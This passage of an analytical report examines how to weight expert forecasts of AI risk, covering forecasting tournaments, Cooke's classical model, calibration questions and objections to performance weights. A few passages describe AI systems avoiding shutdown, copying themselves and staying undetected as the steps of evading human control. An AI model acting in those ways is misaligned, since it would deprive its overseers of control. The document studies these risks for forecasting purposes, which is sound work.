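The experts made the larger errors on climate technology. Hydrogen produced with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines removed 0.01 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The superforecasters expected less change than the experts did in both fields, which made their forecasts less accurate on AI but more accurate on climate technology.

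Across all the questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. A tournament with more questions about AI would probably have favored the experts.

Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual participants failed to beat two simple formulas, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Both formulas assume that nothing new will happen, so an expert who assumes the same could score well and still be wrong about any outcome that involves a new mechanism.

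The institute then divided participants into quarters by accuracy and compared their estimates of various risks by 2100. All the correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The institute concludes that short-term accuracy has so far provided little evidence about whose long-term estimates are most credible. Similarly, in AI Digest's 2025 survey, respondents who expected human-level AI sooner were about as accurate in forecasting benchmark results as those who expected it later.

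### What a correlation near zero shows

The institute could compare forecasters' accuracy only with their opinions about long-run risk, because nobody knows yet whose opinions are right. The result means that accuracy gives no reason to favor either side of the debate, but accurate forecasters may still be better at judging long-run risk.

Suppose the best possible estimate of some risk is 3 percent. Three accurate forecasters say 2, 3 and 4 percent, and three inaccurate ones say 1, 3 and 5 percent. Both groups average 3 percent, so accuracy and estimated risk are uncorrelated, even though the inaccurate forecasters' errors are twice as large. An analyst could look for this pattern by comparing the spread of estimates within each quarter. Closer agreement among accurate forecasters would be only weak evidence that they are right, since they may share habits or sources.

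If the best estimate is far from the middle of the group's opinions, accurate forecasters should lean towards it, provided that their skill extends to long-run risk. A correlation should then appear, but noise could hide it. Luck affects the accuracy scores, and people might give different risk estimates if asked again. The questions also covered several subjects, while skill on AI questions may be what matters for AI risk. The expected correlation is

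observed r = true r × √(R₁ × R₂) × c,

where R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of the accuracy score and the risk estimate, and c is the correlation between accuracy on AI and accuracy on the whole set.

The table assumes a true correlation of 0.3, R₁ = 0.5, R₂ = 0.8 and c = 0.5. The assumed reliability is only 0.5 for 38 questions because many were about events that nearly everyone expected not to happen, and the AI results depended on the same burst of progress. The last column gives the chance that a study of 169 people would find a statistically significant correlation.

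| Source of noise added | Expected correlation | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 98 percent |
| Luck in the accuracy score | 0.21 | 79 percent |
| Unstable risk estimates | 0.19 | 70 percent |
| Mixed subjects | 0.09 | 23 percent |

Under these assumptions, the tournament would miss a moderate relation about three times in four. A true correlation of 0.7, which is very strong, would shrink to 0.22, but a study of this size would still detect it 83 percent of the time. The results are therefore fairly good evidence against a strong relation between accuracy and any one view of the risk, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

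The institute would need about 870 participants with the same mix of questions to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the moderate relation. If all the questions were about AI and the accuracy score were equally reliable, about 215 would be enough. The institute's LEAP panel is better suited to this test because its 399 experts and superforecasters answer many near-term and long-run questions about AI.

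### The case for partial validation

In *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*, Cooke (2013) accepts that in most studies nobody can observe the targets in time for the decision. He argues that experts who are more accurate than average on the calibration questions are unlikely to be consistently less accurate than average on others. At worst, they might be no better than experts chosen at random. On this view, a partial test is better than relying on untested experts, because most experts on past panels had poor statistical accuracy. In *Deep and shallow uncertainty in messaging climate change*, Cooke (2014) also objects that people often invoke "deep uncertainty" to avoid putting numbers on what they don't know.

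But choosing experts at random is less accurate than averaging the whole panel. In the tournament, the median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. The classical model often gives nearly all the weight to one or two people, and if their scores are irrelevant to the target, the panel loses most of the benefit of averaging. Even with closely related questions, the performance-weighted combination in Colson and Cooke's cross-validation had only 75 percent of the statistical accuracy of equal weights on the held-out questions.

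The selected experts could also be worse than experts chosen at random. If little changes for several years, people who expect no change will score well and receive more weight, even though they are the least prepared for a new mechanism. The second ice sheet panel had a similar difficulty, since its calibration questions covered a period in which no ice sheet had collapsed.

An analyst can allow for this by mixing the two sets of weights according to how likely they think the skill is to carry over. In the example of experts A and B, performance weights gave a 29 percent probability of high cyber damage and equal weights gave 17.5 percent. If the analyst thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the calibration questions test the right skill, the mixed estimate is about 26 percent. For a target that needs a new mechanism, the analyst might put that chance at 30 percent, which would make the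 mixed estimate about 21 percent. These chances are judgments too, so the analyst should choose and publish them before seeing anyone's score.

### When failure is stronger evidence than success

A wrong answer about the near future can be a good reason to doubt an expert even when a right answer proves little. One of the tournament's questions is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by 2030 that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent probability and experts 9 percent. If it happens, the experts will have given the actual outcome nine times the probability that the superforecasters did, but if it doesn't, the superforecasters will have given the actual outcome only 1.09 times the probability that the experts did.

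All four AI results in the tournament were of the more informative kind. If they were independent, they were about 65 times as likely under the experts' probabilities as under the superforecasters'. If one burst of progress caused all four, the ratio is closer to three. Even that lower ratio is a reason to give the superforecasters less weight on questions about the pace of AI progress.

Whether this should also reduce confidence in their estimates of catastrophic risk depends on the basis for those estimates. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 skeptics of AI risk, mostly superforecasters, and 11 experts concerned about it. After eight weeks of reading and discussion, the median skeptic put the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI by 2100 at 0.12 percent, and the median concerned participant put it at 20 percent, according to the institute's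 report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. An existential catastrophe meant human extinction or a collapse from which civilization could not recover.

The groups agreed about much of the path to advanced AI. Asked whether AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95 percent of economically relevant domains by 2100, the median skeptic gave a probability of 90 percent and the median concerned participant gave 88 percent. They disagreed about how often such systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would remain to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. A skeptic who badly underestimated progress on MATH could therefore move their forecast for advanced AI to an earlier date and leave their risk estimate almost unchanged.

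The failure would still count against the skeptics' broader assumption that the world usually changes slowly. Their median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned group. If a low estimate of risk depends on that delay, surprisingly fast progress is a reason to reconsider the estimate.

### Questions that would change long-run estimates

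Participants in the same project also looked for questions, mostly resolving by 2030, whose answers would change their views on the risk by 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. For a typical pair of participants, the answer was expected to narrow the gap between their risk estimates from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, a reduction of about 5 percent. Near-term economic effects and many measures of AI capability, the subjects on which calibration questions are easiest to find, seemed less useful.

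The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that a question that would settle a large disagreement is unlikely to exist, because people who knew of one would already disagree less. The groups also had different doubts. Concerned participants mostly chose questions about alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), while skeptics preferred questions about lethal technologies and demonstrations of harmful power-seeking. An analyst who asked only one group for useful questions would miss those that might change the other group's minds.

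In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) developed a more systematic way to find questions. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about events that would change their estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They wrote 75 questions based on the interviews. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and how likely they would consider extinction if the event did or did not happen.

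The researchers used these answers to calculate the value of information, which depends on how much an answer would change someone's belief and how likely that answer is. A question about an event that would greatly change someone's belief has little value if the event almost certainly won't happen. They expressed the result as a percentage of the value of knowing for certain whether AI will cause extinction.

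| Question | Share of maximum value |
|---|---|
| Will AI cause large-scale deaths, followed by an ineffective response, by 2050? | 6.34 percent |
| Will AI systems seriously restrict many people's money, votes, movement or other rights by 2030? | 3.55 percent |
| Will developers have to spend over $5 million trying to disable a power-seeking AI by 2050? | 1.59 percent |
| The best of ten popular questions from forecasting websites | 0.28 percent |

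Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. But McCaslin and colleagues had only eight people rate the questions, and some of the forecasts were very quick. Conditional forecasting is also a separate skill. Alexander reports that AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier.

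Most of these questions would make poor calibration questions because they are about rare events and many will resolve too late for the analyst to use them in weighting the experts. Their answers are most useful as evidence about the target question, so the analyst should ask every expert for a new estimate when an answer arrives.

To decide how much weight to give each expert's judgment about an unprecedented event, the analyst can test the experts on smaller, measurable parts of the same mechanism. Evading human control, for example, would require an AI system to try to avoid shutdown, copy itself to another computer, and stay undetected there. Experts could predict how often a new model tries to avoid shutdown in a test, how many of the steps needed to copy itself it completes, and how many hours it stays undetected by a security team in an exercise. Someone who repeatedly predicts these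 results better than a trend line has shown some understanding of the mechanism. Like other safety tests, however, these exercises don't show how a system would behave if it had a real chance of escaping.

### Discounting the whole panel

Researchers on a project to model the risks of transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society on the scale of the industrial revolution, argued that most questions about AI safety lack the clear definitions and early answers that make ordinary forecasts easy to check. They therefore planned to use experts first to understand the debate, without trying to settle it. In one exercise, participants sorted cards with AI safety terms into groups and explained their choices, which showed where people used the same word for different things.

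The researchers still wanted probabilities, because anyone who makes a decision about AI relies on some estimate of the risk, even if it is unstated. But they proposed treating the reliability of long-term forecasting as a separate uncertainty. If that reliability is low, the model's users should have less confidence in all its conclusions. Performance weights, by contrast, shift influence from some experts to others without accounting for the chance that everyone on the panel is a poor judge of the target.

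An analyst who doubts a panel's long-term forecasts can widen its ranges for quantities, but a single probability is harder to adjust. If the panel puts a 2 percent probability on losing control of an AI system by a certain date, doubts about long-term forecasting don't show whether that figure should be higher or lower. Moving it towards 50 percent would treat ignorance as evidence of danger, while moving it towards zero would assume that an unprecedented event is unlikely. The analyst can instead report the range of the experts' estimates alongside the 2 percent, and explain which assumptions about how control could be lost separate the high estimates from the low ones.

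## Which experts would gain weight and whether that is legitimate

Performance weights give some experts more influence and others less, so the panel and the people who use its estimates have reason to ask who gains. That can depend more on which questions the analyst chooses than on the experts' ability.

### The same two experts on different questions

Experts A and B from the earlier examples answer ten questions about benchmarks. A's counts, from the lowest bin to the highest, are 1, 4, 4 and 1. B expected slower progress and has counts of 1, 2, 3 and 4. They then answer ten questions about how fast businesses adopt AI and how the public reacts to it. B's counts are now 1, 4, 4 and 1. A expected too much and has counts of 4, 3, 2 and 1.

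The table shows the experts' weights, assuming A and B have equal information scores. As before, A puts a 30 percent probability on high damage from AI-enabled cyberattacks and B puts 5 percent. The last row adds ten more benchmark questions, on which both experts repeat their earlier results.

| Questions | A's score | B's score | A's share of the weight | Panel's probability of high damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
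| 10 on benchmarks | 0.83 | 0.006 | 99 percent | 30 percent |
| 10 on adoption and reaction | 0.006 | 0.83 | 1 percent | 5 percent |
| 10 of each | 0.015 | 0.015 | 50 percent | 17.5 percent |
| 20 on benchmarks, 10 on adoption and reaction | 0.016 | 0.00006 | over 99 percent | 30 percent |

The panel's answer is six times as high with one set of ten questions as with the other, although neither expert has changed an opinion. An even mix of benchmark and adoption questions gives the experts equal scores, so the panel's answer is again a plain average. But if the analyst asks twice as many questions about benchmarks as about adoption, A again gets nearly all the weight, despite a poor score. If the analyst used equal weights whenever nobody scored above 0.05, the panel's answer would stay at 17.5 percent with either mixed set.

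Results can be unstable even when the calibration questions are all of one kind. Cooke and Goossens removed each of the 16 calibration questions in turn from their expert panel study of Dutch office rents. The combined answer's scores barely changed, but removing any one of eight questions changed the answer itself about as much as the experts differed from one another.

### Which groups would gain on an AI panel

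The table gives reasonable guesses based on what each group works with.

| Group | Questions likely to help | Questions likely to hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory researchers | Benchmark scores, computing power, new models | Adoption by businesses, ordinary users' gains from AI |
| Academic computer scientists | Published methods, independent tests of public models | Unreleased systems, company revenue |
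| Forecasters | Slow-changing quantities, events with a known past rate | Sudden jumps in AI capability |
| Security, biology and policy specialists | Attacks, laboratory work, legislation | Benchmark scores, computing power |

Researchers at AI labs use the newest systems every day and sometimes know results before publication. But familiarity with a field can make people too optimistic about it. In *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, researchers forecast whether repeated experiments would confirm earlier findings. When a study was in the forecaster's own area, 63 percent of forecasts put the chance of success at 75 percent or more, compared with 51 percent for other studies. Forecasts in people's own areas were also slightly less accurate, though that difference may be due to chance. Lab staff could similarly overestimate how useful their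 products are. In METR's trial, the machine learning experts were badly wrong to expect that AI would save programmers 38 percent of their time, but the economists' forecasts were also badly wrong.

There is little evidence that a university post makes someone a better or worse judge than a job elsewhere. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* compared 76 people who answered questions about the Great Barrier Reef, of whom 33 worked at universities, 25 in government and 18 elsewhere. The three groups did not clearly differ in accuracy, calibration or informativeness, and neither did people of different ages or titles. People who had published at least one report or paper were somewhat better calibrated than those who had not. With groups this small, the study could have missed moderate differences.

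Forecasters have the advantage of practice with probabilities. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* found that people's accuracy correlated moderately with their numeracy and their self-reported expertise in statistics, but found no relationship with education, publications or experience. These analyses were exploratory, but they suggest that a test answered in percentiles gives numerate people an advantage whatever the subject. The more accurate participants were also more likely to say that a claim was outside their expertise.

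Forecasters' record on AI depends on the questions. Superforecasters did worse than domain experts on AI progress in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, but better than virologists at predicting how novices would do in a laboratory. At the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe, some participants thought good generalists could compete with specialists on certain estimates, while others doubted that this would extend to highly technical subjects. It is unclear whether superforecasters can judge how much a given AI ability helps with a particular step of a cyberattack. Calibration questions drawn from uplift trials would test this better than questions about benchmarks.

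Specialists in security or biology could lose most of their influence if the calibration questions are mainly about AI, even when the target question depends on how criminals or laboratories work. Policy specialists are the hardest group to test because much of what they know concerns institutions and motives. An analyst could ask them how many bills on a list will pass, or how many companies will miss a reporting deadline.

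None of these studies compares all four groups on the same AI questions. LEAP could do so if it publishes accuracy by profession. Until then, an analyst has no good reason to favor a whole group in advance.

### Status as an alternative

Instead of asking calibration questions, a panel's organizers could give more weight to the experts whom colleagues respect most. Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, tested whether highly respected experts give better answers. They ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand for 123 specialists in medicine, ecology, biosecurity and related fields. After brief introductions, participants privately rated how well they and everyone else would do on a set of test questions. They then answered five to ten factual questions from their field, discussed them and answered again.

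Participants largely agreed about who the leading experts were. The correlation between people's ratings of themselves and their colleagues' ratings of them ranged from 0.68 to 0.94 across the workshops, even where most participants had not met before.

The ratings were a poor guide to accuracy. Their correlation with the size of people's errors ranged from −0.39 to 0.22 before the discussion and from −0.47 to 0.12 after it. A negative correlation means that highly rated people were closer to the truth. None of the 12 correlations was statistically significant. Nine were negative, so highly rated people may be slightly more accurate, and each workshop was too small to detect a slight advantage. But the correlations after discussion, weighted by the number of participants, average about −0.18, which would explain only about 3 percent of the variation in accuracy.

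Burgman and colleagues found that a group's average answer after discussion was generally at least as accurate as the answer its most highly regarded member gave before discussion. This comparison favors the group, because only the group's answer could benefit from the discussion. The study measured the accuracy of best guesses, so it doesn't show whether high-status experts are better at judging their own uncertainty. Still, it gives little support for using reputation instead of a test.

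### Cooke's case for legitimacy

Roger Cooke set out four principles that a method must satisfy to count as scientific. In Cooke and Goossens's summary, they are:

- Accountability: reviewers can examine all the data, including experts' names and answers, and reproduce the results.
- Empirical control: the analyst checks the quality of experts' quantitative answers against evidence.
- Neutrality: the method encourages experts to state their true opinions and does not bias the results.
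- Fairness: the analyst does not judge experts before processing their answers.

The experts and the study's sponsor agree to a method that satisfies these principles before anyone knows the result. Nobody has to personally believe the result, but anyone who later rejects it must show that the method violated a necessary condition that nobody had mentioned before. Disliking the result or losing money because of it is not a sufficient reason.

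This agreement gives experts some protection. A sponsor can't drop the method just because its favorite expert scored badly, and an expert who scores low loses influence under a rule they accepted. Hanea and Nane acknowledge that some specialists in expert judgment reject the classical model, but they know of nobody who has identified a further necessary condition that it violates.

Cooke and Goossens report that experts on past panels "overwhelmingly" supported the idea of measuring performance. People who object to such tests may have declined to take part, so this support doesn't show that AI researchers in general would accept the tests.

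The studies fall somewhat short of the first principle. They publish experts' names and qualifications but don't publicly link the names to the answers. This lets experts speak freely, but readers can't tell whether the person with most of the weight works for an AI company. An AI study could keep individual answers anonymous and still publish the total weight given to experts from each type of employer.

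### Objections and practitioners' replies

The swapped weights of A and B support a serious objection to this case, that choosing the questions amounts to choosing the experts. An analyst who writes mostly about benchmarks can decide the outcome even while treating every expert equally afterwards. This can happen without any intended bias, because benchmark results are the easiest facts to find. Cooke and Goossens are right about the formulas when they write that it is "impossible to tweak these measures for extra-scientific expediency", but an analyst can still tweak the questions.

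Cooke's standard reply to doubts about calibration questions, given in *Building on Foundations*, is to ask people to imagine two experts, one who is accurate and informative on the questions and one who is wildly overconfident. If people would still give the two equal weight on the target, the calibration questions have failed. This is a useful test, but a sponsor who answers after seeing the scores may be influenced by which experts scored best. The analyst should ask the sponsor and the experts before the panel meets, and replace the questions if many of them would still want equal weights.

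Equal weights also depend on someone's choice of whom to invite. If 12 of a panel's 20 members work for AI companies, equal weights give those companies' staff 60 percent of the influence. Anyone can see this from the list of members, but few readers could work out which experts a set of calibration questions favors.

AI developers have strong commercial and geopolitical reasons to play down the risks of their systems, as Jackson and colleagues point out. A developer's employee could answer every calibration question honestly, earn a high weight and then understate the risk on the target question. The scoring rule doesn't prevent this, because nobody will score the target answer.

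Cooke says gaming the method is possible in theory but would be easy to spot. In all the panels he and his colleagues ran, they suspected only one expert of answering according to business interests. This is only modestly reassuring, because a slightly low estimate of an unobservable risk looks like an ordinary opinion. The analyst should ask all the experts to disclose their interests, and should calculate the result with and without AI companies' employees. Readers should know about any large difference, though it would not prove dishonesty, because employees may have good reasons for their views.

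A third objection concerns minority views on catastrophic risk. Suppose nine experts put the probability of a catastrophe at 0.1 percent and one puts it at 20 percent. The equally weighted average is about 2.1 percent. If the tenth expert scores badly on the calibration questions and receives no weight, the panel's answer falls to 0.1 percent and loses a warning that might have justified precautions. If only the tenth expert receives weight, the answer is 20 percent. A single expert did receive all the weight in 15 of the 45 older panels that Cooke and Goossens reviewed.

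Practitioners who have had to defend zero weights reply that an expert can receive one without being incompetent. According to Colson and Cooke, a zero more often means that adding the expert's answers would only dilute those of the best performer. In the Great Lakes study, the medians were similar with and without the seven experts given zero weight. But the analyst measures dilution on the calibration questions. If those questions have little to do with the target, an expert whose answers add nothing on them might still add something important on the target.

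Practitioners can also point out that the classical model does not exclude people arbitrarily. On the office rents panel, combining the best-calibrated manager with the third-best would have scored higher than using the best manager alone. The model did not allow this because it would have meant skipping the second-best manager, whose statistical accuracy score was 0.15, and including one who scored 0.02. Cooke and Goossens accept a lower combined score in such cases so that experts' influence does not seem haphazard.

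Equal weights can also misrepresent a minority. If a panel of five includes the only person in a field who holds a certain view, equal weights give that view a fifth of the influence. Cooke and Goossens quote US Nuclear Regulatory Commission guidance suggesting that a weight of 1/100 might better represent the wider community. But that weight reflects how many people hold the view, whereas a performance weight of zero is easy to mistake for evidence that the view is wrong.

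The fourth objection is that the public never agreed to the rule. An agreement between experts and a sponsor does not bind the people who would suffer from a catastrophe, and some of them may see the calibration questions as a quiz that silenced a critic. Jasanoff (2020) argues in *Judgment Under Siege* that assessments of complex social and technological change typically have no single outcome that everyone accepts as correct. The political theorist Cathrine Holst notes that people seldom consider better decisions alone enough to justify political rule, because democratic procedures also have value in themselves.

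These arguments apply more strongly to some questions than to others. The question of how many ransomware victims there will be next year has a correct answer, so a test of who estimates such numbers well is relevant. But no calibration score entitles an expert to decide whether society should accept a 1 percent risk of disaster in exchange for faster medical research, which is a question about values.

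The public's reaction still matters for factual estimates, because a regulator can't rely on a panel that nobody trusts. CHDS's *Uncertainty, Legitimation and Resources* summarizes a seminar in which the risk analyst Tim Bedford argued that a method must be acceptable and convincing to influential stakeholders. One way to achieve this is political consensus, Cooke and Goossens's term for inviting equal numbers of experts from each stakeholder group and weighting them equally. European and American nuclear agencies chose this approach for a series of accident studies. It makes the balance of interests visible but doesn't try to give better judges more weight.

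### Possible remedies

Experts who expect fast AI progress and experts who expect slow progress could each submit 20 questions to someone outside the panel. That person would remove the faulty ones, draw the same number at random from each list, and fix the final set before anyone answers. This would prevent an analyst from favoring one side by accident. Each camp might still choose facts that its members already know, so questions about the future would work best. An even split also assumes that both lists are equally relevant to the target, which the camps may dispute.

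With A and B, an even set of questions led back to equal weights. That result would disappoint a sponsor who had paid for 20 questions, but it would show that neither expert was reliable across the whole subject.

Limits on the weights would reduce the damage from a poor set of questions. A cap of 30 percent, for example, would have stopped one expert from getting 98 percent of the weight in the study of political violence. But a cap doesn't help an expert with no weight, because the analyst may divide the excess among the other experts who passed the cut-off. Protecting a minority view requires a minimum weight. In the example of the ten experts, guaranteeing the tenth expert 2 percent of the weight would raise the panel's answer from 0.1 percent to about 0.5 percent.

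Limits on experts' weights reduce the influence of the best experts and let the worst keep some. They also weaken experts' incentive to answer honestly, since an expert who is sure to reach the cap gains nothing from a better score. The limits are arbitrary, so the analyst has to set them before seeing the answers.

A simpler limit is to give equal weight to everyone who scores above 0.05. An example from Hanea and Nane shows why small differences in scores deserve little trust. Two invented experts give the same ranges for ten questions and differ only in four medians, which one of them gets exactly right. Because a true value equal to the median counts in the bin below it, two true values change bins, and this expert scores 0.39 while the other scores 0.83. With equal information scores, the expert with the four exact medians would get only 32 percent of the weight, although Hanea and Nane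 consider both experts well calibrated.

Another remedy is to publish several results side by side. For A and B, the report would give 30 percent with the benchmark questions, 5 percent with the adoption questions, and 17.5 percent with equal weights. A regulator would see that the answer depends on which expert to believe, and could ask A and B why they disagree about cyber damage. Cooke says in *Building on Foundations* that the analyst's arbitrary choices, such as the cut-off, should be open to this kind of check. But every interest group may quote the figure it likes best, so before the panel meets, the analyst should state which weights will give the main result.

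This is probably the best remedy for a target like cyber damage, because it takes little extra work once the experts have answered and keeps every expert's opinion visible. But each set needs enough questions to produce a meaningful score.

Finally, the analyst can weight everyone equally and use the scores only as feedback. Before answering the target questions, each expert would learn privately how many true values fell outside their ranges and on which side. After seeing four true values above the 95th percentile, Expert B could widen the ranges or explain why cyber damage is different. In all six of Burgman and colleagues' workshops, average accuracy improved substantially after participants saw and discussed one another's answers. They did not see their own scores, so the study supports feedback in general more than this particular kind.

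Overconfident experts who ignore feedback keep their full influence, but no expert loses influence because of questions that may be irrelevant. Feedback is therefore better than performance weights for a target like loss of control, where experts disagree about what the test results mean.
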